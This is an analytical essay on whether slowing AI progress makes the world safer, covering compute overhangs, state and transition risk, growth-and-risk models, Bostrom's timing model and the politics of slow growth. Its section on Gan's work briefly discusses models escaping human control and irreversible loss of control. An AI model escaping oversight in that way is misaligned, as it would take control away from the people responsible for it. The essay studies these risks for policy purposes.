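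Of the unplanned slowdowns, one in chips looks the most promising. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises why he thinks better hardware is bad on balance. It brings AI sooner, lets people build AI by brute force with less understanding of how it works, and makes it easier to compete for small projects, which may care less about safety. Slower progress in chips would have the opposite effects.

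Bostrom thought computers were already good enough for many of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate. The guide reports a reader's objection that people in the 1960s could easily have thought the same. Events have since strengthened this objection. A worldwide halt in chip progress in 2014 would have left researchers without the models they now study and without an assistant that can review 9.2 million records. A halt today would do less harm to safety research because those models already exist.

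A funding crash would hit the companies where many safety researchers work. A company running out of cash has a reason to keep the people who improve its products and let others go. Cheap second-hand chips might then help universities do safety research, but anyone building AI carelessly could buy them too.

A shrinking research population would take the longest to have any effect, and it would make alignment researchers even scarcer. More money can't quickly fix that shortage, because people need years of experience to judge which research is worth doing. If AI systems could replace the missing researchers, they could do so in both alignment and capabilities research.

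Only a deliberate slowdown can be designed to protect safety research, and even then the design is difficult. Carlsmith calls halting further progress "red-lighting" and approving new steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". An agreement limited to red-lighting would be simpler to enforce, but it might forbid the experiments on real models that the extra time was meant for. If it allowed those experiments, inspectors would have to distinguish them from attempts to make AI more capable.

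Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. A missile shield can protect a country but might also make it more willing to strike first, because it would no longer fear retaliation. When Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people deal with dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it now.

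### The overhang objection

A slowdown might only delay progress. If one input to AI keeps accumulating while another stalls, AI may advance suddenly once the stalled input recovers. Researchers call the unused input an overhang.

Suppose AI normally advances one step a year and becomes dangerous at step three. Governments ban all further training for two years, but companies keep buying chips and thinking of new designs. When the ban ends, AI catches up with its old path within three months and still reaches step three at the end of year three. The ban has not delayed dangerous AI. It has also left safety researchers hardly any time to study the intermediate models, because the first two steps happened in three months instead of two years.

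If AI recovers only one of the two lost steps, it becomes dangerous about a year later than it would have without the ban. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much of the lost progress can be stored up.

There are several reasons to expect much less than all of it. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so they would buy fewer during a long ban. Progress in algorithms would also slow if experiments stopped. In 2023, large technology companies could easily have spent far more on AI than they did, but they now spend so much that they have less room for a sudden increase.

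A jump also requires somebody willing to make it. Governments that agreed on a ban could agree to lift it gradually, for example by allowing training runs to double in size each year. A rival outside the agreement might not wait, but that is a reason to include the rival rather than to abandon the idea. When a slump ends, however, nobody controls the pace of the recovery. If investors suddenly regained confidence after a funding crash, they would probably all return at once.

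One advantage of a general slump is that it slows chips, algorithms and spending together, leaving little computing power unused. The danger is greater when the number of researchers falls but chips keep improving, because a small team with one good idea might then have a huge amount of computing power already available. Bostrom worried that an intelligence explosion under such conditions would leave people less opportunity to respond.

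Progress in algorithms can also weaken a ban while it is still in force. Algorithms are harder to monitor than chips, so Carlsmith warns that any computing power that escapes a ban becomes more powerful over time. If inspectors miss 5% of the world's chips and software becomes three times as efficient each year, the hidden chips can do 27 times as much after three years, which is more than all the world's chips could do at the start. Bans on computing power may work for a few years but not for decades, unless governments can also slow the spread of better algorithms.

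### When a year is worth most

An extra year of safety research is probably most valuable just before AI becomes dangerous. Researchers can then study models that are most like the ones they worry about, with help from the most capable AI assistants they have had.

This is the reasoning behind Plan C in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). Under this plan, if governments can't agree on a global pause, companies that take alignment seriously should wait until the last possible moment to use up their lead over less careful rivals. A company six months ahead could spend almost all of that time on alignment and still finish first. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous. It also requires companies to know how close they are to dangerous AI and how far behind their rivals are, and they could easily be wrong about either.

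An unplanned slump spreads its delay over the whole period instead. In the earlier example of a slump that delays AI by ten years, only about sixteen months of the delay come during the last tenth of the work. The rest comes earlier, when models are less like the dangerous ones.

Suppose safety researchers do one unit of work a year, and AI assistants raise this to five units a year during that last tenth. The slump then adds about fifteen units of safety work. A deliberate two-year slowdown at the end adds ten, which is two-thirds as much for a fifth of the delay. The slump adds no safety work if it makes safety researchers more than about 28% less productive throughout.

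For philosophy and law, the earlier years may be just as valuable as the later ones, and a legislature that starts work only two years before the danger arrives is too late. So the case for a long slump is strongest for people who think, like Dai, that the hardest problems are philosophical, and much weaker for those who expect to solve alignment mainly by experimenting on very capable models.

In Bostrom's 2026 analysis of when to launch superintelligence, the answer depends on both how great the danger is at the start and how fast it falls during a delay. If researchers find the easy solutions first, the danger falls quickly in the first year or two and more slowly afterwards, so the tenth year of a slump would do much less good than the first.

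### What people want to do with the time

In 2022, few people who feared AI were trying to slow it down. Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that this was a mistake. She wrote that people's first guess about whether to try should be a strong "probably", and that they should think hard before dismissing every way of doing it.

By July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the world might need the option to buy time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they didn't ask for an immediate one.

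Amodei called for a slowdown in September. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees to confirm that they have. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how to use AI. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies need to pace frontier AI development and promised to give independent evaluators similar access.

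Researchers and commentators disagree about how much time is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this optimism rather than arguing for it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI doing some of the safety research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the two countries probably have to reach an agreement.

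Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades. Researchers could use it to work on alignment, or to find ways of making people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment later. He still wants companies to prepare for Plan C in case governments never agree to a pause.

The online discussion *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* shows that the value of extra time depends on the goal. One participant thought someone could reasonably put the chance that alignment requires a pause of 10–30 years as low as 15%, but found Anthropic's racing "pretty crazy" even at those odds. Another put the chance at about 5% and replied that raising it to 50% wouldn't change the strategy. To this second participant, cutting the risk of disaster from 40% to 20% seemed a better aim than holding out for a risk below 5%. Someone with that aim can regard a one-year delay as one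 of the most useful things anyone could achieve, even though someone who shares the first participant's view could dismiss it as far too short.

The strongest objection is that a short pause might never end. *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause*, a forum essay, argues that there is a considerable chance society would impose a lasting ban, and notes that some existing technology bans may never end. Under a lasting AI ban, the extra time wouldn't help make AI safe, because nobody would build the AI. Carlsmith wants governments to be able to slow AI when safety requires it, but fears that an international system strong enough to do so could concentrate too much power.

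So far, the concrete steps are small. Amodei proposes a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if this rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

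Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly little, since even over six generations of models the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and estimates that if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. He estimates that delaying the first stage of a model's training by six weeks while other research continued would push full automation back by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

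All these delays are short, and a slump would gain less than a week if AI is as close as the AI Futures Project believes. Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain more time if other companies adopted it, and they could spend those two weeks studying the new model.

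## Whether a slower world is a safer one

A slump that delayed advanced AI would give people more time to prepare for it, but they would spend that time exposed to the risks of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The delay would make the world safer only if better preparation removed more danger than the wait added.

### Two kinds of risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates the longer the world stays in a given condition. Each year with large nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war, so fifty such years are nearly five times as dangerous as ten. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, arises once, during the move to a new technology. Going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it, just as, in Bostrom's example, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the risk.

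Bostrom then imagines a lever that speeds up or slows down the world's large-scale development, such as technology and wealth, while everyday life goes on at its usual pace. Slowing the world adds state risk, because people spend longer in each dangerous condition. It may cut transition risk if they use the time to prepare. He thought a ten-year delay would add very little state risk at present and might make later transitions much safer.

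*Superintelligence 27* mentions the Great Filter as a reason to doubt how safe waiting is. Nobody has found signs of other civilisations, so some filter may usually stop life from spreading through space. Hostile AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that had destroyed its makers could itself spread through space. If the filter lies ahead of us, it is more likely to be some other danger, and waiting could expose us to it. But the filter may lie behind us, for instance because life almost never begins, and then we can infer nothing about the coming century from the lack of signs.

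### How long a wait is worth

Suppose advanced AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived on schedule, and every twenty years of extra preparation halve that chance. Other dangers have a constant hazard rate h, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover. The chance of surviving both a wait of T years and the transition is:

e^(−hT) × (1 − 0.2 × 2^(−T/20))

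| Wait | Transition risk | Total risk if h is 0.1% a year | Total risk if h is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 years | 14% | 15% | 22% |
| 20 years | 10% | 12% | 26% |
| 57 years | 3% | 8% | 45% |
| 200 years | almost none | 18% | 86% |

The best wait is about 57 years if the hazard rate for state risk is 0.1% a year, but waiting isn't worthwhile if the rate is 1%. In either case, the first year of waiting removes about 0.7 percentage points of transition risk. It adds about 0.08 points of state risk at the lower rate and 0.8 points at the higher one. Waiting stops being worthwhile at a hazard rate of about 0.87% a year.

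If preparation doesn't improve, waiting only adds risk. If transition risk stayed at 20%, a 57-year wait with a 0.1% risk each year would raise the total risk to 24%. A slump might also slow preparation without stopping it. If transition risk took forty years to halve instead of twenty, a ten-year delay would lower the total risk to 17.6%, compared with 15% at the faster pace.

The gain is small if AI is close. If AI is due in 2034, a slump might delay it by eight months. At the lower hazard rate, that delay would lower the total risk by only about 0.4 percentage points, even with preparation at full speed.

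### Why faster progress could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people concerned about humanity's survival should usually want faster technological progress. Their simplest model includes only state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If you plot this rate against time, the area under the curve is the cumulative risk X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X).

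Suppose the world has to pass through three levels of technology before it becomes safe, with hazard rates of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.2% a year. If it spends thirty years at each level, X, the total hazard, is 0.24 and the chance of survival is 79%. If progress is twice as fast, the world spends fifteen years at each level and the chance rises to 89%. If a slump halves the original speed, the world spends sixty years at each level and the chance falls to 62%.

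People in the faster world would reach the most dangerous level after fifteen years instead of thirty. Growth would make their world more dangerous for a while, but they would also leave that level sooner.

In this model, moving more slowly through the same levels of technology never improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen at some point, and a temporary burst of progress can't change that. If the hazard rate eventually falls fast enough, faster progress brings safety sooner.

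Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of surviving five thousand. Going back to an earlier level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that the hazard may have been much lower in 1924, but a world that returned to that year's technology would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

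MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if he stops halfway. If we are living in a time of perils, a limited period in which humanity can destroy itself but can't yet prevent it, stagnation prolongs that period. Aschenbrenner likewise writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

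But catastrophe is certain only if stagnation lasts forever and people never make the world safer by other means. Ordinary slumps end, and countries can dismantle warheads or improve their relations without inventing anything.

In this model, a slump can even reduce risk if an explosion later makes up for it. Suppose technology falls behind for 25 years and then jumps back to where it would have been. If higher levels of technology are more dangerous during those years, the world spends that time at safer levels and loses no time afterwards. This assumes that the slump doesn't delay the explosion and that the jump itself is safe. People who call the slump irrelevant have this future in mind.

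### How wealth buys safety

The simplest model gives no reason to expect that the world will ever become safe. Thorstad has complained that people who believe in a time of perils mostly assert that the danger will pass, without much defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add to the model a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk.

In the main illustration, the hazard rate is proportional to A × x², where A is the most that people could consume with current technology and x is the share they actually consume. If A doubles and people still consume all they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, x halves, and so does the hazard rate. Better technology can therefore make a society safer without reducing its consumption.

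A richer society also has more reason to spend on safety. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while a longer life is worth more to someone who can live it comfortably. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly wants what they produce, but it gives up more for safety as it grows richer. The hazard rate therefore rises and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Kuznets's curve for inequality, which rises and then falls as countries develop. People also have more reason to protect a future they expect to be rich, so the prospect of faster growth can improve safety before the growth arrives.

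In a simulation that starts in 1949, today's hazard rate is set at 0.1% a year. The rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from today on is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the same numbers, if growth fell from 2% to 1% for fifty years and then recovered, the chance of survival would fall by about two percentage points. If growth stayed at 1% forever, the chance would fall to about 42%. The permanent slump is so much worse because growing wealth reduces the hazard rate slowly in this simulation. After its peak, the rate eventually takes about 170 years to halve at 2% growth, so most of the danger comes while it is falling.

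A slump can make catastrophe certain in this model even if progress never stops. With the simulation's numbers, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival. In Jones's idea production function, with β at 3 and a constant number of researchers, technology grows only with the cube root of time. This result applies over thousands of years, though, and AI researchers could overturn it long before then.

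In the model, survival also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer. Otherwise, even the best policy can't prevent an eventual catastrophe.

### The safest speed

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask instead which growth rate carries the least risk. They conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. In 2024, they had emphasised that speeding up all technology usually reduces risk, except when policy fails severely or the speed itself is dangerous. The newer framing makes it clearer that growth can be too fast.

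According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, transition risk can make the safest growth rate finite. This happens if the danger from experiments rises more than proportionally with the speed at which people run them. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

For example, suppose state risk is 0.1% a year, and new experiments add another 0.4% a year when the economy grows at 2%. Suppose also that the risk from experiments quadruples when growth doubles, perhaps because several accidents at once would overwhelm the people who deal with them. The table compares the cumulative risk of making the same amount of progress at different speeds, calculated by simply adding the yearly risks.

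| Growth | Years needed | From state risk | From experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 200 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |

Here a mild slump makes the world safer, but a slump to 0.5% removes the benefit and a deeper one is much worse than no slump. If each experiment carried the same danger at any speed, the fourth column would be 20% in every row, and slower growth would only add state risk. Jones has used a model of this kind. It resembles Russian roulette, where playing more slowly doesn't make each pull of the trigger safer, but a player can avoid the danger by refusing to play. If there were no state risk, stopping would be safest.

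Trammell and Aschenbrenner found in 2024 that good policy can make fast progress safer, even when simultaneous experiments are more dangerous. When more experiments run at once, a government has a stronger reason to pay for protection, and some protection covers many experiments for the same price. Monitoring a city's sewage, for example, can reveal an outbreak from any of its laboratories. But other protection, such as safety equipment, has to be bought for each laboratory. They say their model is in no sense a thorough study of transition risk, and that the effect of speed remains ambiguous.

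A slump reduces risk only if the world is now growing faster than the safest rate. Nobody has measured that rate, and it may differ greatly between nuclear weapons, biology and AI.

### When safety takes time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their own argument. In the counterexample, safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances, and the hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time.

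If technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, it becomes ten times as advanced after 99 years. Safety measures become ten thousand times as effective over the same period, so the hazard rate falls to a thousandth of its starting level. The cumulative risk over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If technology instead grows with 1 + t raised to the power 3/2, it becomes a thousand times as advanced in those 99 years, and the hazard rate falls only to a tenth of its starting level. The cumulative risk is infinite, and humanity has no chance of lasting survival.

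A slump helps with safety measures that need time rather than new technology. The theory of friendly AI would be one if Yudkowsky was right that much of the work has to be done in sequence. Trust between rival powers would be another if it takes years of kept promises to build. But a slump holds back safety measures that depend on technology, such as vaccines and the alignment methods that researchers can test only on capable models.

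The counterexample also shows why "faster growth" is too broad a description. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up everything that affects risk by the same proportion. They expect that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for making diseases may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall speed of development. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could come soon, several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable. This wouldn't require slowing science.

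### Which kind of risk AI poses

In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite building an AI with an unknown but immediate impact as an example of transition risk. The danger that the first very capable AI will have the wrong goals fits this description well. It arises when people switch the system on, and reaching that point sooner doesn't make the goals any better.

Issa Rice explained the difference with a question about rain in a comment on *Existential risk and economic growth*, a post about Aschenbrenner's 2019 first draft of the argument. Running to the door keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hang motionless in the air, you hit the same number however fast you move.

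In Aschenbrenner's model, a sudden leap to the end of growth would remove nearly all the danger, but halting growth for a thousand years would leave the hazard rate unchanged. Rice found this strange and expected a halt to bring the hazard rate close to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Toby Ord had estimated a chance of about 19% that humanity would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Rice removed unaligned AI and unforeseen dangers from this figure, reduced the share for engineered pandemics, and got between 0.3% and 4%.

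Trammell replied that most of Ord's figure comes from technologies that people have yet to develop. He guessed that most of today's hazard rate comes from existing nuclear weapons, climate instability and so on. If that rate is, say, 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it to 0.8%, but it wouldn't lower it from 20% to 1%.

Trammell compared today's world with the same world without ongoing research, while Rice compared a century that includes advanced AI with one that doesn't. Rice's comparison is more useful for judging the downsides of a delay. Even on Trammell's figures, a century without growth would carry about a twenty-fifth of the danger Ord expected, although people would still have to face AI afterwards.

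Trammell's 1% a century was only an illustration, but it is about a tenth of the 0.1% a year used in the 2024 simulation. Using his rate in the waiting example would lengthen the best wait from 57 years to about 122. Much of the case against waiting therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

One participant in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who had AI in mind, thought that rushing through the dangerous period stops making sense if the peak risk is high enough. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.1% a year, and reaching safety requires twenty years at 5%. Those twenty years carry as much risk as a thousand years at today's rate. Someone who cares only about the very distant future may still want to start at once, because we have to go through the dangerous period eventually. But someone who also cares about people in the next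 few centuries has a good reason to wait, especially if waiting could lower the peak. The participant suggested lowering it by spending a larger share of resources on safety, which needn't slow growth.

Advanced AI may also arrive before growth has made people rich enough to spend much on safety. Alex HT, who answered many of Rice's questions, granted that growth's long-term benefits would come too late in that case. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate starts to fall around 2049, and most of the forecasts in this debate put transformative AI before then.

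AI poses state risk as well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction to a company that keeps building stronger models. Each month a model runs adds state risk, because the model could escape human control. Training a stronger model adds transition risk, which depends on how much more capable the new model is, not on how quickly the company builds it. Slowing down therefore adds months of state risk without reducing transition risk, unless safety research makes the later models less dangerous.

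Gan quantifies this using judgments from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes eighteen months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A company could instead devote all its computing power to safety for a time, then follow the full-speed path while still using any spare computing power for safety. The chance of losing control would then be 8%, even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay.

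The plan works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. It quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If a slump in chip progress meant that computing power only doubled, the company would need a quarter of its computing power to do this, leaving less for safety. An unplanned slump also wouldn't make anyone put all their computing power into safety research first.

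*AI acceleration*, a newsletter post, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. Its argument is that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. This is right if the danger grows with the time spent at each step, but wrong if it comes from moving to the next step unprepared. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result isn't an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner.

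### Whether governments would buy the safety

Shulman objects that Aschenbrenner's original model treats safety policy as if all of humanity chose it together, weighing consumption against danger. In his view, that assumes away nearly all of the problem. If humanity did choose together, he argues, it would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared for COVID-19 after seeing earlier coronaviruses such as SARS.

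A country that makes the world safer pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Politicians also care more about their own careers than about global risks. Fear of conquest can make countries build dangerous weapons however rich they are. Shulman therefore thinks the world could already have both high consumption and very low risk if countries could cooperate, and that more wealth won't solve the problem if they can't.

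The 2024 model has the same weakness, since it still assumes that the government chooses the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that worse policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of growth. They argue that slower progress would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting, but an arms race could easily be such a failure.

A possible defence is that the failure to cooperate matters less than people's lack of concern for later generations. If a large country valued the next thousand years as highly as the next ten, it would spend heavily on safety even without foreign help. But greater concern for the distant future can make rivals compete harder, because a government that believes the winner will shape the rest of history has more reason to race.

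Thorstad had a separate objection to the 2020 version. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his work, he thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument for a time of perils. But that model tied danger to how much people consume, whereas the most worrying dangers plausibly come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model withstands this criticism. In it, technology raises the hazard rate directly, but the rate still falls only because people give up consumption for safety.

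That trade may not exist for every danger. A factory can pollute less by producing less, but nobody knows how much consumption people would have to give up to get a reliably aligned superintelligence. Safety measures that achieve little today might also work very well once mature AI can help with them, and a model fitted to today's measures would then be too pessimistic.

### Slow growth and politics

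A slump could make the wait itself more dangerous if, as MacAskill fears, it led people to fight over who gets what. Suppose a group that earns a fifth of national income demands a 6% rise. Meeting that demand would still leave everyone else with 2.25% more income if the economy grew by 3%, but with 0.25% less if it grew by 1%.

The investor Peter Thiel regards stagnation as the greater danger, partly because of its effect on politics. In *The End of the Future* (2011), he argued that technological progress had slowed outside computing, and that democratic compromise depends on most people being able to win most of the time. Without growth, he argued, people can gain only at others' expense, and they start to suspect that the winners cheated. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he also worried that fear of AI and other technologies could lead people to accept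 an oppressive world government.

That second worry is more about deliberate restrictions than an unplanned slump. His account of history also offers some reassurance. If progress has been slow since the 1970s, the world has already had half a century of slowdown, during which the Cold War ended and the number of nuclear warheads fell by more than four-fifths from its peak. But rich countries were still growing during most of those years, so the period doesn't show what happens when growth nearly stops.

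In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued from history that rising living standards tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic, and that stagnation tends to do the opposite. The Great Depression fits this pattern in Germany, where it helped the Nazis to power, but the United States is an exception, since the Depression led to the New Deal there.

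*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall in 41 African countries to test whether falls in growth cause civil conflict, because droughts harm farming economies and wars don't cause droughts. It found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the following year by half. But *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi and Blattman, 2014) studied changes in countries' export prices and found no effect on whether new conflicts began. Both studies are about sudden shocks, mostly in poor countries, so they are weak evidence about decades of slow growth in countries with nuclear weapons.

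In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied twenty advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% after financial crises. They found no similar increase after ordinary recessions. This suggests that a crash in AI investment could do more political damage than a long period of slow growth. Japan, for example, has grown slowly since the early 1990s and remained peaceful and stable.

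A slump could improve or worsen relations between countries. Less trust would make it harder to agree on arms control or AI inspections. But fast growth upsets the balance of power. If a country half the size of its rival grows by 6% a year while the rival grows by 2%, it catches up in about 18 years. If a slump halves both growth rates, catching up takes about 35 years, which gives both countries more time to adjust.

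Very fast growth could strain governments much more than a slump would. FAI's *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) argues that the main danger from AI is that states could collapse if it squeezes thousands of years of economic change into a few months. Governments might then lose the institutions they need to deal with all of AI's other risks.

Slow growth could also make people more willing to accept risky technology, as Lifland suspected. A government with a shrinking tax base would find it hard to restrain AI if AI were its only booming industry. Otchere (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, blames the pursuit of growth itself for the gamble that a few technology leaders are taking. These views are compatible, because people can want growth most when they have the least of it. On Otchere's account, a slump would make the world safer only if it led people to stop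 chasing growth.

The political damage from a slump could cancel the benefit of delaying AI. In the earlier waiting example, a slump delays AI from about 30 years away to about 40. With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the delay lowers the total risk, including risk in the years before AI arrives, from 22% to 18%. If the slump's political effects raised the hazard rate to 0.25% a year throughout those 40 years, the benefit would disappear. If the slump also halved the speed of preparation, a rise to about 0.17% would be enough to cancel the benefit.

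## What delay costs people alive today

The waiting example in the last section included only catastrophes from which humanity would not recover, not ordinary deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If safe, powerful AI could cure most diseases, each year of delay would allow many of those deaths and leave hundreds of millions of people in poverty for longer.

A slump would also cost income. If growth fell from 3% to 1%, the world would lose a total of about 70% of today's annual output over the first eight years, and about fifty times today's annual output over fifty years. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2034, such a slump would delay it by about eight months, during which about 41 million people would die. Even safe AI wouldn't have saved them all, since new treatments take time to test and manufacture.

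### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait for AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing it to heart surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die of the disease without the operation. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics of AI companies often make, to Russian roulette, because a person can safely refuse to play.

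The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means it counts only the interests of people who already exist. They can expect to live about another 40 years on average. Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, and that people would otherwise live another 1,400 years on average after a launch. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds the 40 years people can expect without one as long as x is below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer AI would let people live. If AI added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%.

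The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Most people who want to slow AI would launch it later, once it was safer, so reading the 97% as an acceptable risk would be a mistake.

### How fast safety has to improve

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year (one divided by 40). After a successful launch the death rate is m₁, or 0.07%. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as the risk is down to:

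(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, r is about 10.5% and the launch point is a risk of 18.6%. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. A year of research lowers it by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best wait is only eight months.

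| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The formula also gives the minimum rate at which the risk must fall for any delay to be worthwhile. That rate is 2.3% a year when the starting risk is 50%, 9% when it is 20%, and 37% when it is 5%. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

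The last section's example also started with a 20% risk, which fell by the equivalent of 3.4% a year, and the best wait was 57 years at the lower hazard rate. With the same starting risk and pace of research, the best wait in this model is zero, entirely because it counts ordinary deaths.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The table shows how they change the wait when the risk falls by 10% a year:

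| Assumptions | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AI is also twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

### The death rate in the model

The model greatly overstates the harm of short delays. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so 62 million deaths a year is a death rate of about 0.75%, less than a third of the 2.5% in the formula. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. About half the world's people are under 31, and most of them will not die for decades. In the model, 22% of people alive today die during a ten-year delay, while the true figure would be about 8%.

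This correction makes the best wait much longer. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it becomes about ten years instead of eight months, even if the death rate rises gradually as today's population ages. With the slower progress of the last section's example, it becomes about five years instead of zero. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but the correction matters even so, because it makes delays of several years worthwhile in ordinary cases. A fifty-year delay would still be terrible for people alive today, since most of them would die before it ended.

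The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year. If the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, then by the formula that person should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that AI would bring, and so can wait much longer. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour shorter delays.

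### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

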